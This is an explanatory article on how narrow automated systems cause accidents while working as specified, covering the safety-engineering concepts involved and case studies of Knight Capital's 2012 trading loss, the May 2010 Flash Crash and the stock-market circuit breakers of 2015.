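# Accidents caused by narrow automated systems operating as designed

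## What it means for a system to cause an accident while working as designed

An automated system can cause an accident without breaking down if it follows the rule its makers gave it and that rule is wrong for the situation. People have lost money, electricity or their lives in such accidents in stock markets, on power grids and in airliners, where automatic devices act within seconds and affect one another. In the North American blackout of August 2003, for instance, a relay (a device that disconnects a power line when its measurements cross a set limit) opened a healthy line, and in the investigators' words it "operated as it was designed to do". Judging such a case requires a few terms from safety engineering and care with the phrase "as designed", which people use to mean at least three different things.

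### The basic terms

A narrow automated system is a machine or program that performs one fixed kind of task, either by following rules or by using a trained model. A thermostat that switches on the heating below a set temperature is one example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines narrow AI as a model or system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Narrow automated systems also include equipment that is not usually called AI, such as relays, programs that route share orders to exchanges, and controllers that trim an aircraft in flight.

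A component fails when it does not do what its specification says, as when a smoke alarm stays silent in a burning kitchen because a battery contact has corroded. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) defines failure by a part's requirements, which is stricter than everyday usage because a part that meets a bad requirement has not failed. Leveson, an MIT engineer who developed a systems approach to safety, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop the car in that distance.

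An interaction accident arises from the way parts affect one another, whether or not any part fails. For example, someone steps out for the newspaper, a spring closes the front door, and the latch locks it. The person is locked out even though every part of the door works.

Parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is so little slack or delay between them that a change in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Cars driving nose to tail at motorway speed are tightly coupled because when one brakes hard, the driver behind has no time to respond effectively. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that tight coupling together with hidden complexity makes accidents inevitable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reject this conclusion as too pessimistic in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

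Positive feedback is a loop in which a response strengthens the condition that set it off, as when a microphone howls because it is too near its own loudspeaker. ("Positive" refers to the strengthening, not to whether the result is good.) In a cascade, each automatic response helps to trigger the next, as when one car alarm sets off the alarm of the car parked beside it, and so on down the street. Although a cascade spreads to new devices instead of returning to where it began, a bad accident can involve both processes.

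### Three senses of "as designed"

In the weakest sense, "as designed" means that the system ran as it was coded or set. For example, a processor executed the instructions in its memory, or a relay opened at the value someone had entered. Nearly every computer program meets this standard nearly all the time, even if it has bugs, so the standard rules out almost nothing. In a stronger sense, it means that the system met its specification, which states what the system should do under given conditions. In the strongest sense, it means that the system served the purpose for which its designers built it.

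The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows how these meanings differ. According to Leveson, the landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. This noise was normal and expected. The software engineers had instructions that such signals would indicate a landing, so they programmed the onboard software to shut down the descent engines on receiving them. The engines cut out early and the spacecraft crashed. The software ran as coded and met its specification, and the legs met theirs, but the system did not achieve its purpose, a soft landing.

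The accidents at issue involve systems that operate as designed, meaning that they behave according to their specification and settings, whatever their designers may have hoped for. Bengio and colleagues instead define a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. Under that definition, one could fairly say that the lander's software malfunctioned, since no one intended a crash. The two definitions differ over whether "intended" refers to the text of the requirement or to what its writers hoped to achieve. The text is the better guide to what needs repair because an engineer can check it.

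The practical way to check is a bench test after the accident. Investigators feed each part, or an identical copy, the inputs it received on the day and compare the output with the specification. If every part passes, no component failed, and the cause lies in the specifications or in how the parts affected one another. The lander's legs would produce their usual noise on the bench and the software would again switch off the engines, so both would pass.

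One weakness of the test is that the line between component failures and interaction failures depends on how one divides the system, as Peter Ladkin points out in his writing on how to classify the components of complex systems. If the lander's legs and software count as two parts, neither failed, but if they count as a single touchdown detector, it failed because it registered a landing in mid-descent. Ladkin suspects that a system may have no indivisible "unit" components. A sensible working rule is to divide the system where its makers did, at the points where they wrote separate requirements and could have run separate tests, but this is a convention and some cases will stay arguable.

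The bench test also needs a specification to compare against. Leveson observes that where no one has stated or assumed any requirement, any behaviour is acceptable, so nothing can count as a failure. Assumed requirements include those so obvious that any competent user would take them for granted, and a part that breaks one of these has failed even if nobody wrote the requirement down. A firm therefore can't pass every test just by having no written specification.

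### The specification gap, verification and validation

If every part of a system worked as specified and an accident still happened, the remaining explanation is a specification gap, the difference between the behaviour in the system's specification and the behaviour the situation required. In the car industry, an older set of standards from the international standards body ISO, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the intended function is safe. *Safety of the intended functionality*, ISO (2022), covers hazards in vehicles free of such faults. One of its examples is an adaptive cruise control that follows the vehicle ahead too closely because its specification for following distance is incomplete. Another is a car that cannot process an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign.

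ISO also uses the term "triggering condition" for the particular circumstance in which a previously harmless gap leads to dangerous behaviour. A gap can go unnoticed for a long time because a car may cover hundreds of thousands of kilometres with a perfect record before it passes the unusual road sign. ISO distinguishes these gaps from limits of technical capability, such as a sensor with too short a range, where the engineers may have known what the situation required but lacked the means to provide it. In AI research, Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem called goal misspecification, in which the objective that developers specify is an imperfect proxy for the goal they had in mind.

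Engineers try to catch these problems beforehand through verification and validation. NASA's systems engineering guidance, in *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, down to each "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, under realistic or simulated conditions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the usual shorthand: verification checks whether we built the system right, and validation checks whether we built the right system. The bench test repeats verification after the accident, so a system that passes it despite having caused harm was verified, or could have been, and validation should have stopped it.

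Validation might not have prevented the accident. In the view of Kroll and colleagues, both checks test whether components meet their specifications under assumed conditions, and neither generally captures how a complex system made of those components will behave in real use. NASA's validation is broader, since it tests end products with typical users. How much that helps depends on the system. A team could have tested the lander's legs and software together in a simulated descent, and a faithful simulation would have shown the engines cutting out. But nobody can put a continent's power grid on a test stand, or a stock market full of other people's programs. Engineers can simulate those too, but specification gaps are very often scenarios that no one thought of, so the simulations won't include them.

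### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Whether a trading loss at the American broker Knight Capital came from a system working as designed depends on which sense of "as designed" one uses. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares at the time. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

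The system was an order router called SMARS. Its only job was to receive customers' orders ("parent" orders) from other parts of Knight's platform and send smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it had filled each parent. The router still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counting function added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped the code once the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counting function to an earlier point in the router's code. No one retested Power Peg afterwards to check whether it would still work if called.

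In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight's staff installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the old code instead of the new.

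When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Because the counting function had been moved, the server sent child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the router. From 212 customer orders, the router obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 19,000 per order and roughly 1,500 per second. The router kept sending orders because it received no stop signal, without any positive feedback, and it was linked so tightly to the market that its orders became trades at once.

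By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had and some got better ones.

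Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails to a group of Knight staff, each naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff did not generally read them, and no one acted on them. Once trading began, the technology team had to look for the fault while the router was still live. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change was a reasonable guess, but only the new code had been preventing the old Power Peg code from running on those servers. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg there as well, which made the problem worse.

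The SEC found that Knight had violated the 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to keep controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The missing controls included a comparison of orders entering and leaving the router, and a firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders. *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (SEC, 2013) reports a $12 million penalty and describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

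The router ran as coded. The eighth server executed the instructions it held, and an engineer who loaded the same file and sent the same flag would get the same flood of orders. But the router did not meet its specification. Power Peg was supposed to stop when an order was full, and after 2005 it could not, which is why the SEC calls the code defective. The code would fail a test of that requirement, and the SEC notes that a retest in 2005 could have found the fault. Even if Power Peg had no specification of its own by 2012, nine years after Knight retired it, the router as a whole did, and stopping once an order is filled is among the most basic requirements for an order router. The router also failed to serve its purpose, since no one at Knight wanted any of these trades.

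Knight is therefore a boundary case, an interaction accident that did contain a component failure. The equipment around the faulty code fits the definition better. Knight had a control that capped the price of orders, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as the 212 had. Staff could watch the firm's positions on a screen, but it had no automated alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volume was high. Apart from that lag, these tools seem to have done what Knight built them to do. Knight had reviewed its controls for compliance with the rule in 2011, but the SEC found that this review consisted largely of listing the existing controls and confirming that they "functioned as intended". This was verification, and the reviewers did not take up the validation question of whether those controls could stop a runaway router.

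### Why better components are sometimes no help

In the SEC's announcement about Knight, Daniel Hawke, who headed the agency's market abuse unit, said brokers must look at each component of their systems and ask what would happen if it malfunctioned. In Knight's case this is good advice, because the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event, and double-checking is an ordinary way to make a component more reliable.

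The same advice would not have helped the Mars lander, where no component malfunctioned. Better legs would have produced the same expected noise, and a backup computer running the same software would have followed the same requirement and shut down the engines at the same moment. Leveson argues that more reliable parts could not have prevented a chemical reactor accident in Britain, because every part, including the software, worked as specified. Finding and removing the unsafe interaction would have helped. ISO concedes that a gap in a specification could be called a kind of fault, but it covers such gaps in a separate standard because the measures against them are different.

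A system can cause an accident while working as designed because reliability and safety are different properties. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but its safety depends on where it is fired. Leveson also claims that most major accidents occur while the system is operating with high reliability, but that claim would need a count of accidents to support it. The gun example is enough to show the more modest point that a part's test results cannot establish whether it is safe in a given setting.

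Some methods of hazard analysis, such as systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), have engineers look for dangerous interactions among machines, people and surroundings without first assuming that something breaks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends STPA for advanced AI partly because it covers processes "operating as-designed".

Misdiagnosing the cause of an incident can lead to deaths, as in an aviation case that Leveson describes. After several incidents with Airbus A300 aircraft, a service bulletin set out a modification to the two flight control computers. No one had formally listed the computers as a cause of those incidents, perhaps partly for political reasons, and the modification was recommended instead of mandatory. China Airlines judged that it was not urgent and decided to wait until the computers next needed repair. On 26 April 1994,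 one of its unmodified A300s crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The design of the flight control software was one of the factors in the crash.

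## The Flash Crash of May 2010

Automatic selling rules helped drive down a stock market long before most trading was electronic. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. Many pension funds at the time used portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling shares as prices fall. Suppose a fund worth $100 million must not drop below $80 million, and its rule is to hold three dollars of shares for every dollar above that floor. It starts with $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund is worth $94 million, $14 million above the floor. The rule now allows only $42 million of shares, but the fund still holds $54 million, so it has to sell $12 million.

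A single fund using portfolio insurance can sell as prices fall without much trouble because it will usually find a buyer near the last price. But when many funds follow similar rules, their sales push prices down and trigger more sales, creating positive feedback. No fund's rule accounted for how many others were about to sell. The presidential commission on the October 1987 crash, led by Nicholas Brady, found that portfolio insurance played a large part in it. It can't have been the whole cause, since shares also fell heavily that month in countries where few funds used it.

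The selling rule at the centre of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 responded to trading volume instead of price. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow was down 1,010 points on the day, about 9 per cent, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange where the trouble began. That figure includes losses from earlier in the day, though some accounts, including UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016), place the whole 1,000-point fall within five minutes. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported a sudden drop of more than 600 points within 15 minutes. The Dow recovered most of its losses and closed 347 points down.

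### The market and the selling program

A stock-index future is a contract whose gains and losses follow a share index, so an investor can bet on the whole market without trading the shares. The E-mini, the most heavily traded future on American shares, follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. A fund that owns shares can hedge by selling E-minis, because if the market falls, its gains on the futures offset its losses on the shares.

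Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so a market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and holds what it buys until a buyer arrives. High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, do much of the market making in modern markets. A market has liquidity when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. For a seller, liquidity consists largely of waiting buy orders, which a very large sell order would use up at once. Big investors therefore use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them out over time according to a rule.

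The main account of the day is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, released on 30 September 2010 by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its central passages and adds an analysis of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before.

Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton recalled in *Crash Cart* (2010) that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The staff did not name the company, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Waddell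 said that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

The company chose an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes. In the year before the crash, the company had sold the same number of contracts, 75,000, in a day by combining manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. The staff found that this earlier sale took more than five hours. The company therefore sold about 3,750 contracts a minute on 6 May, compared with 250 or fewer in the earlier sale. The market was calmer during the earlier sale, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it shows how much the speed of the sale depended on the choice of rule.

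### How trading volume raised the selling rate

A volume target normally makes sense. Heavy trading usually means that many buyers are present, so a large sale has less effect on the price, and when trading is slow the program sells more slowly too. The rule works poorly if volume rises for some other reason.

If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program must sell 1,800 in the next. At 60,000 contracts a minute, it must sell 5,400, even if no new investors want to own E-minis. On 6 May, much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders selling one another contracts that they had bought from the program and did not want to hold for long. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

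The strength of the loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. In a simple example, unrelated business supplies 15,000 contracts of volume a minute, and every contract from the program changes hands eight times in the minute after the rule calls for it. In the first minute the program sells 1,350 contracts, which create 10,800 contracts of volume and raise the total to 25,800. Nine per cent of that is 2,322, which lifts the next total to about 33,600. Each increase is 0.72 times the one before (8 × 0.09), so volume levels off at 15,000 divided by 0.28, or about 53,600, with the program selling some 4,800 contracts a minute. If each contract changed hands more than eleven times, that multiplier would be about one or higher, and volume would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it.

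Actual volume rose by a similar amount, although the calculations above are only an illustration and other traders' selling also contributed. CME Group published the number of E-minis traded in each five-minute period, so readers can calculate how much selling the 9 per cent rule required.

| New York time | Contracts traded per minute (average) | Nine per cent of that |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 14,800 | 1,330 |
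| 2:35 to 2:40 | 32,300 | 2,910 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 49,500 | 4,460 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 55,200 | 4,970 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 41,000 | 3,690 |

The program did not always keep up with its target. In its response to the staff's findings, CME Group (2010) stated that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The market was trading around 50,000 contracts a minute, so the program sold fewer than about 2,500 a minute instead of the 4,460 that the rule called for. A likely reason is that about half of its orders were limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better. In a falling market, a limit order to sell can be left above the current price and go unfilled. The loop was therefore weaker during those minutes than the simple arithmetic suggests.

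### The disappearance of buyers and the five-second pause

High-frequency traders and market makers together had room for less than a tenth of what the program was selling. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how much they traded and how much they held, and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. As a group, these 16 never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

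These limits were an ordinary precaution. Intermediaries keep their positions small because holding contracts in a falling market is risky and being present all the time costs money. In a theoretical model by Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues use to interpret the crash, these constraints are enough for a sudden surge of selling to cause a crash without any bad news, because prices have to fall until they attract new buyers.

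By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, which had bought at first, sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the low, competing with the program for the remaining buyers. At 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. This was little more than one second's volume at the pace of trading in those minutes.

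An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had built it to deal with stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. These orders can set off a cascade, because each sale lowers the price and can trigger the next stop order. Stop Logic pauses trading if pending stop orders would move the price more than a fixed distance, six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction.

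The E-mini reached its low of 1,056 in the same second that the pause began. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose, although the program sold another 40,000 contracts. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The pause interrupted the sequence of forced sales and gave buyers time to act on prices that looked cheap. The better-known market-wide trading halts were not triggered that day, because the first of them required a 10 per cent fall.

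### From futures to individual shares

The selling reached the stock market within moments through arbitrage, the practice of buying something where it is cheap and selling a near-equivalent where it is expensive. As E-minis fell, arbitrageurs bought them and sold either shares in the S&P 500 companies or SPY, a fund that holds those shares and is itself traded on an exchange (an exchange-traded fund, or ETF). This helped the seller of the futures by bringing in buyers from another market.

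Many firms had also set their trading systems to pause when prices moved unusually far. The staff found that these pauses took effect across the market as the fall spread, while people at the firms checked whether the prices were real and how much risk they were carrying. Pausing was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but so many firms paused together, in a common-mode response, that buyers of individual shares suddenly became scarce.

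Some shares kept falling after the futures had turned. The New York Stock Exchange had a safeguard that slowed automatic trading in a share whose price was moving too fast, but orders could still go to other exchanges that had not slowed down and often had fewer buyers. CME Group blames this mismatch for the falls in Procter & Gamble, Accenture and 3M, but its own timings support that explanation only for the first two. The New York exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture at 2:46:10, and the shares reached their lows 83 and 104 seconds later, respectively. 3M reached its low nearly five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in it, so something else must have driven that fall.

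Accenture's shares, which had been trading at about $40, fell to a low of one cent. Stock market rules required market makers to continuously display a price at which they would buy and a price at which they would sell. Those who did not want to trade met this requirement with stub quotes, which were offers that nobody expected to result in trades, such as buying at a cent or selling at $100,000. When the serious orders ran out, the exchanges' computers matched incoming orders with the best price left, which was sometimes a stub quote. Many of the incoming orders came from small investors whose stop orders had turned into instructions to sell at any price.

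Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but a sale at 59 per cent below the 2:40 price remained binding. ETFs made up a disproportionate share of the cancellations. Madhavan found, according to a summary by Kirilenko and colleagues, that the ETFs whose prices fell to stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was spread over many venues. No one cancelled trades in stock-index futures, which all took place on a single exchange with a single trading pause.

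### Whether the program caused the crash

CME Group objected to the prominence of the selling program in the staff's account. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller made more than half of its trades while the market was rising. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises an analysis by Nanex, a market data firm, which concluded that the program never took liquidity from the market and made most of its sales after the low. Nanex gave more weight to a surge in price quotations and to delays in the New York exchange's quotation system.

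This objection is strongest on timing, since the staff's own figures show that the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low and 40,000 after it. The percentages of volume are less persuasive, because gross volume grows each time intermediaries pass the same contract among themselves, even though nobody new has agreed to own it. Kirilenko and colleagues measured a gap of about 30,000 contracts between long-term sellers and long-term buyers in the minutes before the crash, about as many as the program had sold by 2:45. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price instead of waiting for a buyer.

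CME Group also had a stake in how the crash was explained. Its paper of 10 May 2010, four days after the crash, suggested that differing practices among stock exchanges were the cause. CME Group (2015) maintained that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That claim is hard to reconcile with the staff's account, in which the triggering sale took place in that market.

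High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these firms had changed their behaviour by comparing second-by-second changes in their holdings with changes in the E-mini's price. On the three previous days, high-frequency traders had tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, over periods of a few seconds. Traditional market makers did the opposite within the same second. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed but the high-frequency traders' did not. Albert Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* concludes that high-frequency traders' holdings were too small either to cause the crash or to prevent it. Kyle adds that they dampened the fall at first by buying and worsened it later by selling, and that their hot-potato trading sped up the program.

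The regressions show how holdings and prices moved together, but Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from them. Their data cover only completed trades, so they could not observe firms withdrawing offers to buy. Their analysis is also not an independent check on the staff's account, because the staff drew on an early version of it and all four economists had worked for the CFTC or under contract to it. The finding still matters for the question of design, because these programs did not have to malfunction, or even behave unusually, to make the crash worse.

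Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* examines why a sale of this size did so much damage. Normally a seller of E-minis also benefits from buyers of SPY, because arbitrageurs connect the two markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in the futures market and must accept much lower prices. They present what they call "suggestive" evidence that this connection broke down during the crash. This seems to conflict with the staff's account, in which arbitrageurs carried the selling into shares, but both could be right if arbitrage worked early in the decline and failed later. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, one of them compares such breakdowns to the faint early waves of an earthquake and argues for watching cross-market arbitrage more closely.

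### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the American authorities also blamed a human trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. Police arrested him there that month. The CFTC had filed a civil complaint against Sarao and his firm on 17 April, which became public on the 21st (CAIA, *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash*, 2015). The complaint concerned spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade. A large number of false sell orders makes it look as if many people want to sell, which can push the price down and let the spoofer buy cheaply.

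According to the CFTC, Sarao ran a program that placed such orders for more than two hours on 6 May, until 2:40 p.m. New York time, and contributed to the imbalance that led to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea did not settle whether the crash would have happened without him.

The most relevant evidence comes from *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Spoofing orders rarely become trades, so a study of completed trades will miss most of them. Aldrich and colleagues examined the entire order book, including orders that never traded, millisecond by millisecond. They blame market conditions together with a large sell order "implemented in a particularly dislocating manner", as *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports. They support the staff's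 account and think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it.

The balance of evidence favours that view. Sarao may have made a weak market weaker, and the order book did contain false information, but the program's sale better explains the size and timing of the imbalance. The sale could do such harm only in a thin market, so Chilton's judgement that there was "no one culprit" is fair even if one accepts most of the staff's findings.

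### Which parts operated as designed

The selling program worked as specified. Each minute, it aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, although the market did not always fill its orders. The specification lacked any limit on price or time. Someone had chosen that setting when alternatives were available. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, called it "sloppy order execution" in the Los Angeles Times. The fund's staff therefore share responsibility with whoever offered a program that could run without such limits.

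Stop orders, stub quotes and the New York exchange's slow mode also did what their rules required, and their combination produced the one-cent trades. Other parts of the crash are less clearly accidents caused by systems operating as designed. If Nanex is right about delays in the quotation system, a component may have failed to deliver prices on time. Some of the buyers disappeared because people decided to stay out, a decision no specification governed. Sarao's program presumably worked as he wanted, but deliberate deception is not an accident. Other traders' programs that responded to his orders were working correctly on false information.

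CME Group declared that its safeguards had "operated as designed", and the five-second pause did help. Its other controls had much less effect. The exchange rejected any single E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts and any order to sell at more than 12 points below the last price, but it had no rule against selling 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The selling program sent small orders at prices close to the market, so every order could pass both checks. Knight Capital's price cap had a similar weakness two years later, because it also applied to individual orders and could not stop a harmful total.

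## Stock-market circuit breakers in August 2015 and January 2016

A market circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when a price moves too far. American regulators introduced breakers for individual shares after the Flash Crash, and on 24 August 2015 these breakers halted trading more than a thousand times. The rules for restarting trading then slowed the recovery of fund prices. In January 2016, a new breaker in China closed the country's stock market early on two days during the breaker's first week. The breakers operated as designed in both cases. The two episodes give some support to Perrow's argument that safeguards can add danger.

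### The two kinds of breaker

The first American circuit breaker for individual shares, introduced in 2010, halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), it halted trading in large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a mistaken trade, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with a rule called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades at extreme prices before it halts trading.

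This rule sets a band around a reference price, which is roughly the average over the last five minutes. In 2015 the band was 5 per cent either side for large companies and heavily traded funds (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). It was 10 per cent for most other shares, and both bands doubled for the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day. If the reference price is $100 and the band is 5 per cent, no one can trade below $95. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading in that share halts everywhere for at least five minutes. The 15 seconds give buyers a chance to take the offer, so one stray order is less likely to cause a halt.

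The other kind of breaker, which exchanges adopted in 1988, halts the whole market. It now compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), falls of 7 and 13 per cent each halt trading for 15 minutes, unless they come after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

### New York, 24 August 2015

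Prices were already falling before the stock market opened that Monday. E-mini futures reached their limit of 5 per cent below Friday's close, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 per cent down, was 7.8 per cent down by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. These figures come from an SEC staff research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

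SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in individual securities on August 24, 2015, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products (ETFs and similar investments) and 220 in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). The usual number was about 29 a day, according to an estimate quoted in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017). Four-fifths of exchange-traded products did not halt at all, but some halted repeatedly. The consulting firm Cornerstone examined 462 ETFs for the SEC and found that 90 had halted, one of them 11 times.

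Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but it depends on reliable share prices, and on 24 August many were missing. The New York Stock Exchange, whose opening is partly manual on volatile days, had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. Other venues were trading these shares, but orders were few and prices were erratic.

Suppose a market maker knows that 60 per cent of a fund's holdings have fallen by 6 per cent. The other 40 per cent have no reliable price and could be down by between 0 and 15 per cent. The fund's loss is therefore between 3.6 and 9.6 per cent. A cautious market maker will bid as if the loss were close to 9.6 per cent or stay out, especially if it can't sell the shares without reliable prices to protect itself. Halts in individual shares also leave holdings without reliable prices, but late openings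 probably mattered more that morning, since most of the halts were in the funds.

Missing prices can't fully explain why some funds fell further than the shares they held. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, Nasdaq's shares opened on time, yet QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, also fell much further than the shares it held. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the futures price, while an iShares fund strayed far from it and was halted twice. Between the halts, the gap between the iShares fund's best buying and selling prices rose to more than 250 times its average.

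Heavy selling into a market with few buyers explains some of these differences. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of ETFs with the largest surges in volume were seven times as likely to halt as the quarter with the smallest. The ETFs that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to halt as those that lost the fewest. Stop orders added to the selling, as they had in 2010. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that his clients had set orders to sell after a 15 per cent fall but sold at losses of 30 per cent.

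### How the reopening rules prolonged the gaps

NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many ETFs, restarted trading after each halt with an auction. A separate rule kept the auction price within 1 per cent of the last trade for funds above $50, 2 per cent for those between $25 and $50, and 5 per cent for cheaper ones. This prevented wild reopening prices, but it relied on the last trade's price being roughly right.

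Suppose a fund is worth $90 and heavy selling has pushed it down to $75, where trading halts. The auction to restart trading can't set a price above $75.75, however many people are willing to pay $90. Once trading restarts, a 5 per cent band caps the price at about $79.50. Buyers push it up to that cap at once, and if nobody sells at that price within 15 seconds, trading halts again. Getting back to $90 takes three more halts and more than 15 minutes. The price could have fallen faster than it recovered, because the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

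The SEC staff found that NYSE Arca's price limits restricted how quickly ETFs could rebound and may have caused further trading halts. The circuit breaker delayed many funds' recovery, though it did not start the fall, and anyone who sold in the meantime got a poor price.

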